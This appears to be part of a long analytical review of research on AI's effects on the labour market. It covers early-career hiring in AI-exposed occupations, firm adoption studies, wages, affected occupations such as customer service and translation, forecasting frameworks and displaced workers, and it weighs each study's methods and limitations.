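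Rising interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation for the timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* reached a similar result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their 18-point estimate barely changed. But their measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries and may miss how higher rates affected software companies and consultancies. The stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

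Remote work may also be a cause, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that it could account for the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed jobs. In the ADP data, however, allowing for remote work reduces the estimate only from 18 to 15 points. The two teams may be measuring different things, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls and defined juniors by role instead of age.

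With education, interest rates and remote work taken into account, the estimated loss in early-career employment is 8 points. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 3, so the data are consistent with a large effect of AI and, just barely, with no effect.

Finally, the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations. The researchers compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payrolls but only about 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the payrolls show a small gap and the survey shows exposed occupations growing much faster.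 Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's revised immigration estimates, which changed the survey's weights.

The evidence is therefore much stronger for a 23-year-old who wants to work in finance than for one who wants to work in a hospital's back office. AI probably explains some of the gap, since the gap tracks automated use and has kept growing, but nobody has yet shown how much.

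### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Exposed occupations include people at firms that don't use AI, so some researchers compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

Denmark has unusually good data on this question because its statistics office asks firms every year whether they use AI, and a government register records every wage payment each month. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by economists at the Danish central bank, compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported none. Adopters tend to be larger and to employ more graduates, so instead of comparing headcounts directly, the economists estimated each firm's headcount trend in 2021 and 2022 and measured how far the firm later departed from it.

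Two years after firms adopted AI, their employment had fallen about 6 percent further below its own trend than employment at other firms had. By late 2025 the gap was 11 percent. Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff accounted for all of it. Their employment was roughly 15 percent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Again, the cause was reduced hiring, not layoffs. Across all adopters, employment was about 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 percent below in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young graduates.

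The larger adopters changed too, by moving employment from exposed occupations to less exposed ones, a shift that doesn't appear in their total headcount. This may be why American payroll data, in which large firms are over-represented, can show a decline in exposed early-career jobs without a decline in total employment.

Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adoption and slower hiring may both come from the same plan to run a leaner company, as the Danish economists acknowledge. The economists also estimated the trends from only two years, during the recovery from the pandemic, so a firm that grew unusually fast in those years would look as if it had fallen behind when its growth returned to normal. Adopters and non-adopters followed their trends closely before 2023, but this offers limited reassurance because the trends were estimated from those same years.

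An earlier Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found much less. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records up to December 2024. Earnings and hours showed no effect, either for workers who used chatbots or for firms that adopted them. Young workers in exposed occupations did fall behind, as in the United States, but it made no difference whether their employers encouraged AI use. This seriously challenges the idea that AI is responsible, because if AI were replacing young staff, the firms that pushed it hardest should have cut junior employment the most.

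The central bank's data run almost a year longer than Humlum and Vestergaard's, and the gap it found nearly doubled between the two-year mark and late 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard also grouped firms by whether they encouraged AI use, while the central bank's economists grouped them by whether they reported using it. A small design studio could use AI heavily without issuing a policy on it.

American data on seniority look more like the central bank's data. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), as summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), used résumés and job advertisements to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms relative to the others, while senior employment barely changed. The decline was steepest in the most exposed occupations, and employers increasingly left tasks that AI can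 do out of their advertisements for junior staff. This change in the advertisements makes AI a more convincing cause, because a general hiring freeze would reduce their number without necessarily changing the tasks they list. However, résumés are less reliable than payrolls because they cover only people who post them and keep them up to date.

The study covering the most countries found that the mix of workers changed at firms that adopted AI, but hardly any junior jobs were lost. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It infers that a company has adopted AI from its advertisements for work involving AI, then looks at the company's affiliates abroad. This avoids some of the problem of firms choosing whether to adopt, because a parent company's decision is less likely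 to reflect conditions in the affiliate's country.

These affiliates reduced the junior share of their staff relative to similar affiliates of other companies, mainly by hiring more senior people. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires 10 more seniors, its junior share falls from 40 to about 36 percent, though no junior has lost a job. The researchers also found hints of modest growth in total employment. Their result covers multinational groups, which may have more room to expand than the small Danish firms. Job advertisements are also an indirect sign of what a company does with AI.

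Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues also studied more than 12,000 European and American firms for the Bank for International Settlements, and found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent without reducing firms' employment. Because firms that choose to adopt AI may already differ from those that don't, they assigned European firms the adoption rates of similar American ones.

### National totals, unemployment and layoffs

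National statistics show little sign so far that AI has affected employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, regularly compares AI exposure and use with a monthly government household survey. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival either. The household survey represents the whole country, unlike ADP's records, but it includes so few young people in any one occupation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found mostly noise when they ran their own analysis on it.

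Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey to study unemployment in the summer of 2026. With difference-in-differences, they compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. The official rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, so the researchers also counted young people who had given up but said they wanted a job. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026.

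*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses state records of claimants' last jobs to follow the share of unemployment insurance claims that come from exposed occupations. The Next Web (2026) reported that the first results showed no mass layoffs but some warning signs in the San Francisco Bay Area and among college-educated workers.

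The researchers tested whether unemployment claims would reveal AI layoffs by comparing claims with the planned layoff dates at six large employers that had publicly announced layoffs because of AI. About 58 percent of the affected employees filed claims within ten weeks, according to TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker, finds no statewide layoff surge*. So the tracker can detect a mass layoff, though it misses many of the people involved. It can hardly detect a hiring freeze, because someone who has never had a job usually can't claim.

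Since the autumn, some analysts have seen stronger signs that AI is reducing employment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026), published in November, includes two. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, calculated that annual productivity growth in information, professional services and finance, the three industries that use AI most, had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 percent since 2022. A Goldman Sachs chart of industries outside technology showed higher unemployment where AI exposure was higher.

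Both signs are weaker than they look. Productivity is output divided by labour, so it rises when firms cut staff for any reason, including having hired too many during the pandemic. Basmajian himself thought only about 15 percent of jobs were affected. The Goldman chart compares industries that differ in many other ways, a problem that difference-in-differences is meant to address.

Two weeks later, Goldman's economists said that the expected wave of AI layoffs had not come in 2026 and that the low-hire, low-fire market would probably last another year (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). In December their colleague Sarah Dong described AI's effect as increasingly visible, but only in a few industries (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). She put the layoffs that companies attributed to AI at about 1,200 in October and 208,000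 since May 2023, an average of roughly 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss more than a million people in an ordinary month.

Counts of job cuts attributed to AI depend on what employers choose to announce. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since that sounds better than admitting to weak sales, and another may replace workers with AI without saying so.

### Why careful studies disagree

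The Budget Lab and Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree less than they appear to, and both can be right. In the ADP data, early-career workers made up about 7 percent of employment in late 2022, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, so this group was around 4 percent of all workers. An 11 percent fall in the group's employment reduces total employment by less than half of one percent over three and a half years, which a national survey could easily miss.

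Many of the reassuring results also come from data about people who have jobs or recently had them. The Danish study of chatbot users follows employed workers' hours and earnings, and the California tracker follows people who have lost a job. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, neither source is likely to show it clearly.

Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, as do the data of Johnston and Makridis, who found that American sectors with more exposure to AI gained employment. In the ADP payrolls, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points over 2022 to 2024 and about 20 by mid-2026, so a study with data ending in 2024 had a smaller gap to detect.

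A study can also find no effect because its data are too coarse. The Danish central bank's economists repeated their analysis on the same firms using annual company accounts, the kind of data that most studies of adoption use. The result was consistent with anything from an 8 percent loss to a 5 percent gain, a range that included nearly everything they had found in the monthly records. The European and American study by Aldasoro and colleagues also uses company accounts, so its finding of no job losses may not conflict with the Danish finding.

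Comparing firms and comparing occupations also measure different things. Suppose an accounting firm adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes clients from a rival, then hires five people while the rival dismisses eight. A comparison of the two firms would make AI look good for employment, though the town has lost three accounting jobs. A firm that expects AI to do junior work next year may also stop hiring juniors now, but it would count as a non-adopter.

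Researchers still disagree about why employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Tucker (2026) used government records and found that early-career hiring dropped in exposed industries just after ChatGPT came out, but that some of the decline may have started earlier. The Danish central bank's study is the best evidence that AI plays a part, because it follows individual firms before and after adoption. The best evidence against this is Humlum and Vestergaard's finding about employers' encouragement. Neither study settles the question, and data from 2027 may help more than reanalyzing the same years.

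### Has pay fallen instead of employment?

When firms need less of a kind of work, they can employ fewer people to do it, pay them less, or both. But AI could raise pay in an occupation that is losing jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw on Autor and Thompson's argument that if AI takes over the simple tasks in a job, the remaining work takes more expertise, so fewer people can do it and it pays more. If AI takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and its pay may fall.

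In the ADP payroll data, base pay trends differ little by age or exposure to AI. Average pay could mislead, because it rises when a firm stops hiring beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. The researchers therefore also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs. Among young new hires, starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of the income in some exposed professions, so firms may have cut these without it showing in the data. Economists at the Danish central bank also found no response in wages.

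In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable change in employment in highly exposed occupations, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023. They applied difference-in-differences to 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using Anthropic's data on actual AI use. They estimate the wage loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

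These results don't fit well with AI as the cause. Service workers had the largest decline, 24.3 percent, and the lowest-paid quarter of occupations declined 10.7 percent. Top earners had no significant decline, even though highly paid office workers are among the heaviest users of AI. Wages for low-paid Americans rose unusually fast just after the pandemic and then slowed, so a comparison that starts in 2015 and splits at 2023 could reflect that slowdown rather than an effect of AI. An occupation's average pay also changes when its mix of workers changes, which researchers can correct for with individual payroll records.

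Pay can also fall for people who never enter the occupation. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their college major was to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop neither raises the unemployment rate that Fairlie and Wu examined nor lowers the average pay of programmers.

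## Which occupations have lost work, and which are forecast to?

An average across hundreds of exposed occupations can hide heavy losses in a few of them. In November 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's office for data on jobs and pay, listed 18 occupations that it thought it was reasonable to expect AI to affect. Employment in these occupations, which have about 10 million workers, fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. The bureau made the list before the 2025 figures existed, so it did not choose occupations because they shrank that year, although some may already have been in decline.

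The group looks stable largely because the number of medical secretaries and assistants grew quickly. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6 percent, its second annual decline in a row. These are the largest losses the Daily Herald reported.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | −4.8% (130,180 jobs) | May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives (non-technical products) | −2.3% (28,670 jobs) | May 2024 to May 2025 |
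| Secretaries and assistants (except medical, legal and executive) | −1.8% (31,030 jobs) | May 2024 to May 2025 |
| Credit authorizers, checkers and clerks | −26.2% | May 2022 to May 2025 |
| Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys | −20.8% | May 2022 to May 2025 |
| Sales engineers | −13.2% | May 2022 to May 2025 |

### Customer service representatives

Customer service representatives lost about one job in twenty within a year. According to destinationCRM's *AI Is Causing a Major Shift in Customer Service*, the research firm Forrester found that job postings in the field were 10 percent below their pre-pandemic level, although the country now has more jobs in total. Forrester also found that salaries had stagnated since mid-2025 while other workers got raises.

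Many American companies have moved call-centre work abroad, so AI may not be the only cause of job losses among American agents. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that call-centre employment overseas is still rising fast. If AI could already do the whole job, companies would have little reason to keep hiring agents in other countries. Some American agents therefore probably lost their jobs to people on lower wages, and the American employment figures don't show which losses were due to offshoring and which to AI.

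Employers can also cut too many jobs. Studies by Forrester and Gartner suggest that companies that focus only on cutting staff often rehire for similar roles within a few years, according to the trade publication CMSWire. Part of the reason may be that routine queries take less time than difficult ones. Suppose a call centre takes 60 routine queries a day, at five minutes each, and 40 difficult ones, at twelve minutes each. If AI answers all the routine ones, it handles 60 percent of the queries but only 38 percent of the work, or 300 of 780 minutes. A manager who dismissed 60 percent of the staff would soon need to rehire some of them.

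The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects in *Occupations with the largest job declines* that employment of customer service representatives will fall by about 142,000, or 5.3 percent, between 2025 and 2035. That is only slightly more than the occupation lost in the year to May 2025, so the forecast can be right only if the decline slows sharply. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different counts.

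### Translators and interpreters

Translators have competed with software for longer than most office workers have. The public radio station Michigan Public (2024) reported in June of that year that the predicted mass loss of translation jobs had still not happened. However, research on the preceding decade suggests that machine translation had prevented new jobs from being created.

VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) compares American local labour markets after Google launched its Translate mobile app. Translator employment fell in the areas where more people used the app. Those areas may have differed in other ways, and the app is much older than today's chatbots, so the result is a poor guide to the size of the effect now. The Oxford economist Carl Frey has estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation,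 according to the British professional body ITI (2026).

The United States had 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, according to official figures reported by the trade publication Slator. If Frey's 28,000 is the shortfall in jobs at the end of the period, the occupation was about a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. This could have happened without large layoffs.

The more recent evidence looks worse. Over the past five years, translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak, and their typical pay has dropped below the average for the whole economy, according to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* analysis. If total employment grew, the number of translators fell by less than their share did. With 5 percent growth, for example, a 20 percent smaller share would mean 16 percent fewer translators.

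One translator of legal and academic texts said that rates per word had fallen by about half. At that rate, translators would have to correct machine drafts twice as fast as they used to translate to earn the same per hour. But translators also said that comparing the original and the draft line by line is tiring, so many of them probably don't work that fast.

Official statistics count interpreters, who work with speech and often in person, together with translators. The government forecast that the combined group would grow by 1,800 jobs from 2023 to 2033, partly because of a more diverse population and the spread of video services for users of American Sign Language. In these figures, new interpreting jobs at hospitals could therefore offset a loss of document translation jobs at agencies.

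### Writers and illustrators

Many writers and illustrators are freelancers, who can lose most of their income without losing a job. If a client cuts its commissions from ten articles a month to two, the loss doesn't appear in employers' payrolls or layoff announcements. Employment data therefore probably understate the damage to these occupations.

Economists have reported recent job losses in graphic design. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing American payroll growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, mostly in technology, management consulting and graphic design, the Miami Herald reported. In December his colleague Sarah Dong also listed graphic design and marketing among the industries in trouble, according to Wilkins. These statements don't establish how many designers have lost work. Companies also cut design and marketing budgets when sales are weak, with or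 without AI.

Goldman counts proofreaders, typists and typesetters among the occupations that earlier technology damaged most, in their case through word processors and spelling checkers.

### Clerical staff

Employment of credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell 26 percent in three years, the steepest recent loss in the table, but this loss is also one of the hardest to attribute to AI. Lenders used software to score applicants long before ChatGPT, and people apply for fewer loans when interest rates rise, as they did in 2022. Employment of general secretaries fell 1.8 percent, continuing a decline that began when managers started typing their own letters.

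Job postings are a better test because researchers can use them to compare occupations within the same industry. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, by Dodini and Smith at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, makes this comparison for Texas, using an Anthropic measure of the tasks for which people use Claude. Clerical staff and editors score high on this measure, and software developers and web designers score higher. For every ten-point difference in the share of tasks that AI can automate, postings in the more exposed occupation had fallen 5 percent further by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent further by early 2025. Existing firms cut their postings by similar amounts, so the decline did not come mainly from new firms that need fewer people.

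The comparison stays within industries, so a general slump in technology hiring can't explain this result. The result could still reflect something other than AI that hurt office jobs more than other jobs in the same industry, such as the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The overall effect is also modest, with Dodini and Smith estimating that AI reduced online job postings in Texas by 2.6 percent in 2025.

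Goldman's economists studied 25 occupations that earlier inventions had hit especially hard, including file clerks, payroll clerks, data-entry workers and telephone operators. Employment fell by about 25 percent on average in the five years after the new technology arrived, and by almost 60 percent among photo processors, according to a Chinese-language article by Zhao (赵), *5年消失25%岗位*. Because Goldman chose occupations that technology had damaged, the 25 percent average is closer to a bad case than to a typical one.

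In most of the 25 occupations, employment fell mainly through separations. The yearly separation rate rose in 19 of them, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by 0.7 points. For AI, American payroll data so far show less hiring but no rise in dismissals. Either AI is affecting employment differently from earlier technology, or the separations have yet to come. The second is a serious possibility because Briggs found that companies automate mostly in recessions.

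### Why these occupations and not others

The work that has declined most tends to be separable, meaning that someone can hand it over with little explanation and use the result without knowing how it was produced. A translator, for example, receives a contract as a file and returns the translation as another file. AI can draft a teacher's lesson plan just as easily, but the plan is useful only to someone who then teaches the class.

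Exposure scores miss this difference because they treat a job as a list of independent tasks. Two occupations can therefore have the same score even though one consists of orders that a machine can complete and the other of steps that depend on the same person doing the rest. The advocacy group TechEquity criticises the scores on this point in *AI & Jobs*, its review of 28 widely cited publications. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges the same limitation in the exposure categories it published in August 2026.

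An occupation can also lose separable work without the employer automating anything, because customers and colleagues start using AI to do it themselves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* classified work-related messages from business users of ChatGPT and found that 16.8 percent concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation, compared with 21.8 percent that concerned tasks from the user's own. The rest concerned general tasks such as writing e-mails. A sales manager who asks ChatGPT to translate a brochure may be taking work from a translator, or she may be translating something she would never have paid for, and the messages alone aren't enough to tell which.

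Lower prices can bring in more customers, but this protects jobs only if the new customers still need a person. People almost certainly translate far more text than they did in 2005 because translation became cheaper. Translators gained little, though, because machines did most of the additional work alone.

In customer service, lower costs may not bring much additional work. Refund requests depend mostly on how many parcels arrive broken, and customers won't complain more often just because complaints are cheaper to answer. If the hypothetical call centre has no more queries than before, AI's 38 percent saving in labour leads to a 38 percent cut in staff.

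Medical secretaries schedule, file and type, as other secretaries do, but their numbers have grown with American healthcare. Demand for them rose because there were more patients and treatments, not because they became cheaper to employ, so the occupation could shrink if that growth slowed.

Graphic design is harder to explain. OpenAI's economists think that demand for it rises unusually sharply when prices fall, which should protect designers, but Goldman's economists see it among the main losers. Customers may need several years to find uses for cheaper designs, or they may find plenty of uses immediately but make the pictures themselves, as people did with translations.

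Some occupations still need a person for reasons that have little to do with how difficult the tasks are. Court reporting is among the occupations most exposed to AI by some measures, but the law in most American jurisdictions requires a person to certify each transcript.

### How forecasters sort occupations

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) is an attempt by OpenAI's economists to forecast where AI will put pressure on jobs first. It sorts 921 American occupations into four groups. Occupations where people can't use AI extensively face less immediate change. Where people can, the occupation may grow if cheaper work would bring in enough customers to keep everyone busy. Otherwise, the occupation will reorganise if a person remains essential, and will face a higher risk of automation if not.

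| Path | Share of jobs | Examples OpenAI gives | Task time AI could affect | Task time with observed ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, roofers | 27% | 6% |
| May grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, financial advisers | 72% | 23% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers | 67% | 15% |
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders | 90% | 24% |

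Richmond used the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues to estimate what AI could do, and OpenAI's own models for the other judgements. He used one model to judge whether an occupation needs a person because someone must take legal responsibility, because the service depends on a relationship, or because the work is physical. He did not count a mere preference for dealing with people, so the forecast leaves out any protection that customer service jobs might get from customers who would rather speak to a human.

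To estimate the demand response, Richmond gave a model a description of each occupation's work and asked how much more of it customers would want over two to three years if its price fell by 10 percent. A 15 percent increase means a demand response of 1.5. Economists have measured few of these responses directly, so the model's answers are educated guesses. Its estimates for teachers range from 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found 0.72. The two may not measure the same thing, but the gap is wide enough to matter because an occupation's path can depend on the demand response.

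Software developers show how imprecise the sorting is. The model estimates that they are among the occupations with the strongest demand response, which suggests growth, but OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) uses them as an example of a job that will reorganise.

Richmond checked the framework against records of ChatGPT use and found about three times as much use in the high-risk group as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. But the table shows almost as much use in the jobs that may grow. The records therefore help identify which occupations are exposed to AI, but hardly help predict which of them will shrink or expand. OpenAI also used the records to build the framework, so they are not an independent test of it.

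Unemployment has not followed the framework either. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change. These figures classify unemployed people by their last occupation, so they leave out graduates who have never had a job. Richmond says the groups are not forecasts of job losses, and they are more useful as a list of occupations to watch. OpenAI later applied the method to the European Union and found a smaller share of jobs with high near-term potential for automation than in the United States.

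Massenkoff and McCrory built Anthropic's observed exposure measure by matching records of work-related Claude use to the tasks in O\*NET. They counted a task only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it as something a language model could speed up, and they gave more weight to tasks that people mostly hand over to Claude than to tasks they work on with it. The records include requests that companies' software sends to Claude automatically, which matters for customer service, where a program may pass on thousands of queries a day.

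Computer programmers score highest. Customer service representatives come next, with over 70 percent of their tasks exposed, followed by data-entry workers. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* notes that the records do not show who is using Claude. A shop owner who asks Claude to answer an angry customer adds to the exposure of customer service representatives. Like other exposure scores, the measure does not forecast employment.

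The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in a September report that around 11 million American workers, about 7 percent of the workforce, may need to change jobs within a decade because of AI, and that the vast majority of them will need substantial retraining (summarised in Gonzalez, 2026, *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement*). Spread evenly, that would be 1.1 million people a year. By comparison, about 2.5 million Americans a year lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position.

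Any such total depends on how fast employers adopt AI and how much labour it saves. In Goldman's forecast, Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. In the past, each 1 percent gain from new technology came with up to 0.6 percentage points more separations and 0.2 points less hiring. Multiplying by 15 gives 9 percent of workers displaced, with a further 3 percent drag on employment from slower hiring. A year earlier, Goldman had estimated 6 to 7 percent displacement from the same 15 percent gain, within a range of 3 to 14 percent, as Lichtenberg reported. The calculation also relies on AI affecting jobs as earlier technologies did.

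McKinsey's and Goldman's totals count people who have to move to other work, so they can be consistent with the government's forecast that the total number of jobs will grow by 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035. Millions of people could lose one job and find another while total employment rises. The forecasts give little information about how good the new jobs will be.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

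Most people who lose a job find another, often at lower pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million Americans who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years, whether or not AI was a cause. In January 2026, 66 percent were working again, about the same share as in the survey two years earlier. Among those who had gone from one full-time job to another, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent. AI may have contributed to this drop, but the earlier group had looked for work when employers were short of staff and raising wages.

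Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the same government survey to look for an effect of AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). People who had lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than others who had lost jobs, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than others to return to full-time work, and younger ones about three weeks longer.

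Mei compared people by their occupation, not by why they lost their jobs. A marketing assistant whose firm went bankrupt counts as a worker from an AI-exposed job, even if AI had nothing to do with the bankruptcy. The longer search may therefore reflect weak hiring in office work more than anything specific to people AI replaced. Because the latest survey took place in January 2026, few of those who lost jobs in 2025 had been out of work for a full year, which makes the one-year figure the less reliable of the two.

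The results resemble what happened after earlier technologies. In April, Goldman's economists published a study of more than 20,000 Americans over four decades. People who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find work than people who lost other jobs, and their pay fell by over 3 percent more when they were rehired, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources. Their earnings grew more slowly over the following decade than those of people who had never lost a job. Losing a job in a recession added about three weeks of unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported.

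Among workers displaced by technology, the younger, college-educated and urban ones lost about half as much in earnings over those ten years as the rest. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, probably because less of their skill was specific to it. AI may therefore hurt young people most by making it harder to get hired, and older people most after they lose a job. Goldman's data cover only people who had a job to lose, so they can't show the effect on young people who haven't been hired.

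According to the summary of Lichtenberg's article, the jobs that displaced workers aged 35 and over eventually find are also exposed to AI. This may be because experience is worth most in similar work; a payroll clerk's, for example, is worth most to another payroll office. Some of these workers may therefore be displaced again.

Clerical workers are the least well placed to cope if AI displaces them. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) rates occupations by how well their workers could manage a change of job. Of the 37.1 million people in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million are poorly placed to change jobs, most of them in clerical and administrative work.

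## How accurate have workers' expectations been?

Nobody can yet fully check workers' forecasts of losing their jobs to AI. Around March 2025, Hartley and colleagues began asking workers how likely they were to lose their jobs to generative AI within two years, so the earliest forecasts run until spring 2027 and the latest until March 2028. Until then, the best available evidence is the job losses so far and how well workers predicted job loss before AI.

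### Job postings and layoffs

Hartley and colleagues compared workers' fears with online job postings collected by the company Lightcast and with the government's monthly household survey, which interviews the same people in consecutive months and so records who has moved from a job into unemployment. They used difference-in-differences, giving each of 85 occupational groups a dose instead of dividing occupations into exposed and unexposed groups. The dose was the share of workers one would expect to use AI given the group's exposure score. They avoided the actual share because a struggling firm may push its staff to use AI to save money, which would make AI seem to have caused the firm's troubles.

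After ChatGPT's release, job postings fell 2.7 percent further in groups with ten points more predicted AI use. The standard error was also 2.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 3 percent. The share of workers moving into unemployment each month rose by 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, and neither result is distinguishable from zero.

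The researchers conclude that the fears have not come true, and that they can rule out anything close to the displacement people worry about. But their upper limit is an increase of about 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who move into unemployment each month. That share is only about 1.1 percent, so the increase would raise it by a third. Over two years it would add almost nine moves into unemployment for every 100 workers, and even the central estimate of 0.14 points would add more than three.

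In the survey, workers in the more exposed half of occupations rated their risk of losing their job five points higher than other workers did. If the two halves differ by about ten points in predicted AI use, which is probably close, the household data cannot rule out either that this extra fear is entirely justified or that it is groundless. The data also count some people who quit as having lost their jobs, and they miss anyone who lost a job and started another before the next interview.

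The result for job postings depends on which exposure score the researchers use. When they replaced the score of Eloundou and colleagues with Anthropic's, which is based on how people use Claude, a ten-point increase in predicted use was associated with a statistically significant 11 percent fall in postings. They are reluctant to rely on this result because a score based on actual use brings back the problem of struggling firms turning to AI to save money.

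That objection is reasonable, but it gives more reason to doubt the size of the 11 percent figure than to dismiss it entirely. Anthropic's score covers Claude users in general, so cost-cutting would have to be common across a whole occupation to raise the occupation's score much. A more likely problem is that programmers score highest, and technology firms were shrinking after the pandemic boom, partly because of interest rates. Dodini and Smith's comparison within Texas industries partly avoids this problem and still showed a fall.

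The older score has the opposite weakness, because it counts many tasks that AI could speed up but that few people had yet given to it. This would hide a fall in postings limited to occupations where people were actually using AI. The effect may well lie between the two estimates. The 11 percent figure also compares occupations that are far apart, by about 38 points on Anthropic's scale. With either score, the rise in moves into unemployment is too small to distinguish from zero, which fits the payroll evidence that employers have mostly cut hiring rather than laid off workers.

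These data are all old for a technology that changes this fast. The household data end in November 2025. The postings data end in February 2025, shortly before the researchers first asked workers for forecasts and when, by the researchers' own count, the use of AI at work was climbing steeply. The postings therefore can't show whether the forecasts were right, only that hiring had not collapsed before workers made them.

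### People who say AI has already cost them a job

A more direct approach is to ask workers what has already happened to them. *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed American adults, which Dixon commissioned in July and August 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent said they had received a promotion or advancement that they thought was related to AI. On each question, 3 to 4 percent were unsure.

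The survey undercounts job losses because everyone in the sample had a job. It left out people who had lost work to AI and were still looking for a job or had given up and retired, but it could include nearly everyone who had been promoted.

The government's survey of displaced workers allows a rough correction to Dixon's 3 percent. It found that 66 percent of those who had lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026. If the same is true of people displaced by AI, Dixon's figure implies that about 4.5 percent of workers had lost a job to AI. This estimate still leaves out young people who were never hired, because they have no lost job to report.

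Other errors probably inflate the figure. Three percent of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people, so a few careless answers would matter. Dixon points out that workers may also not know why they lost a job. Three percent of American workers is almost 5 million people, while Goldman Sachs counted about 208,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since May 2023. That count excludes cuts that employers did not attribute to AI, but a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that some workers blame AI for losses that had other causes.

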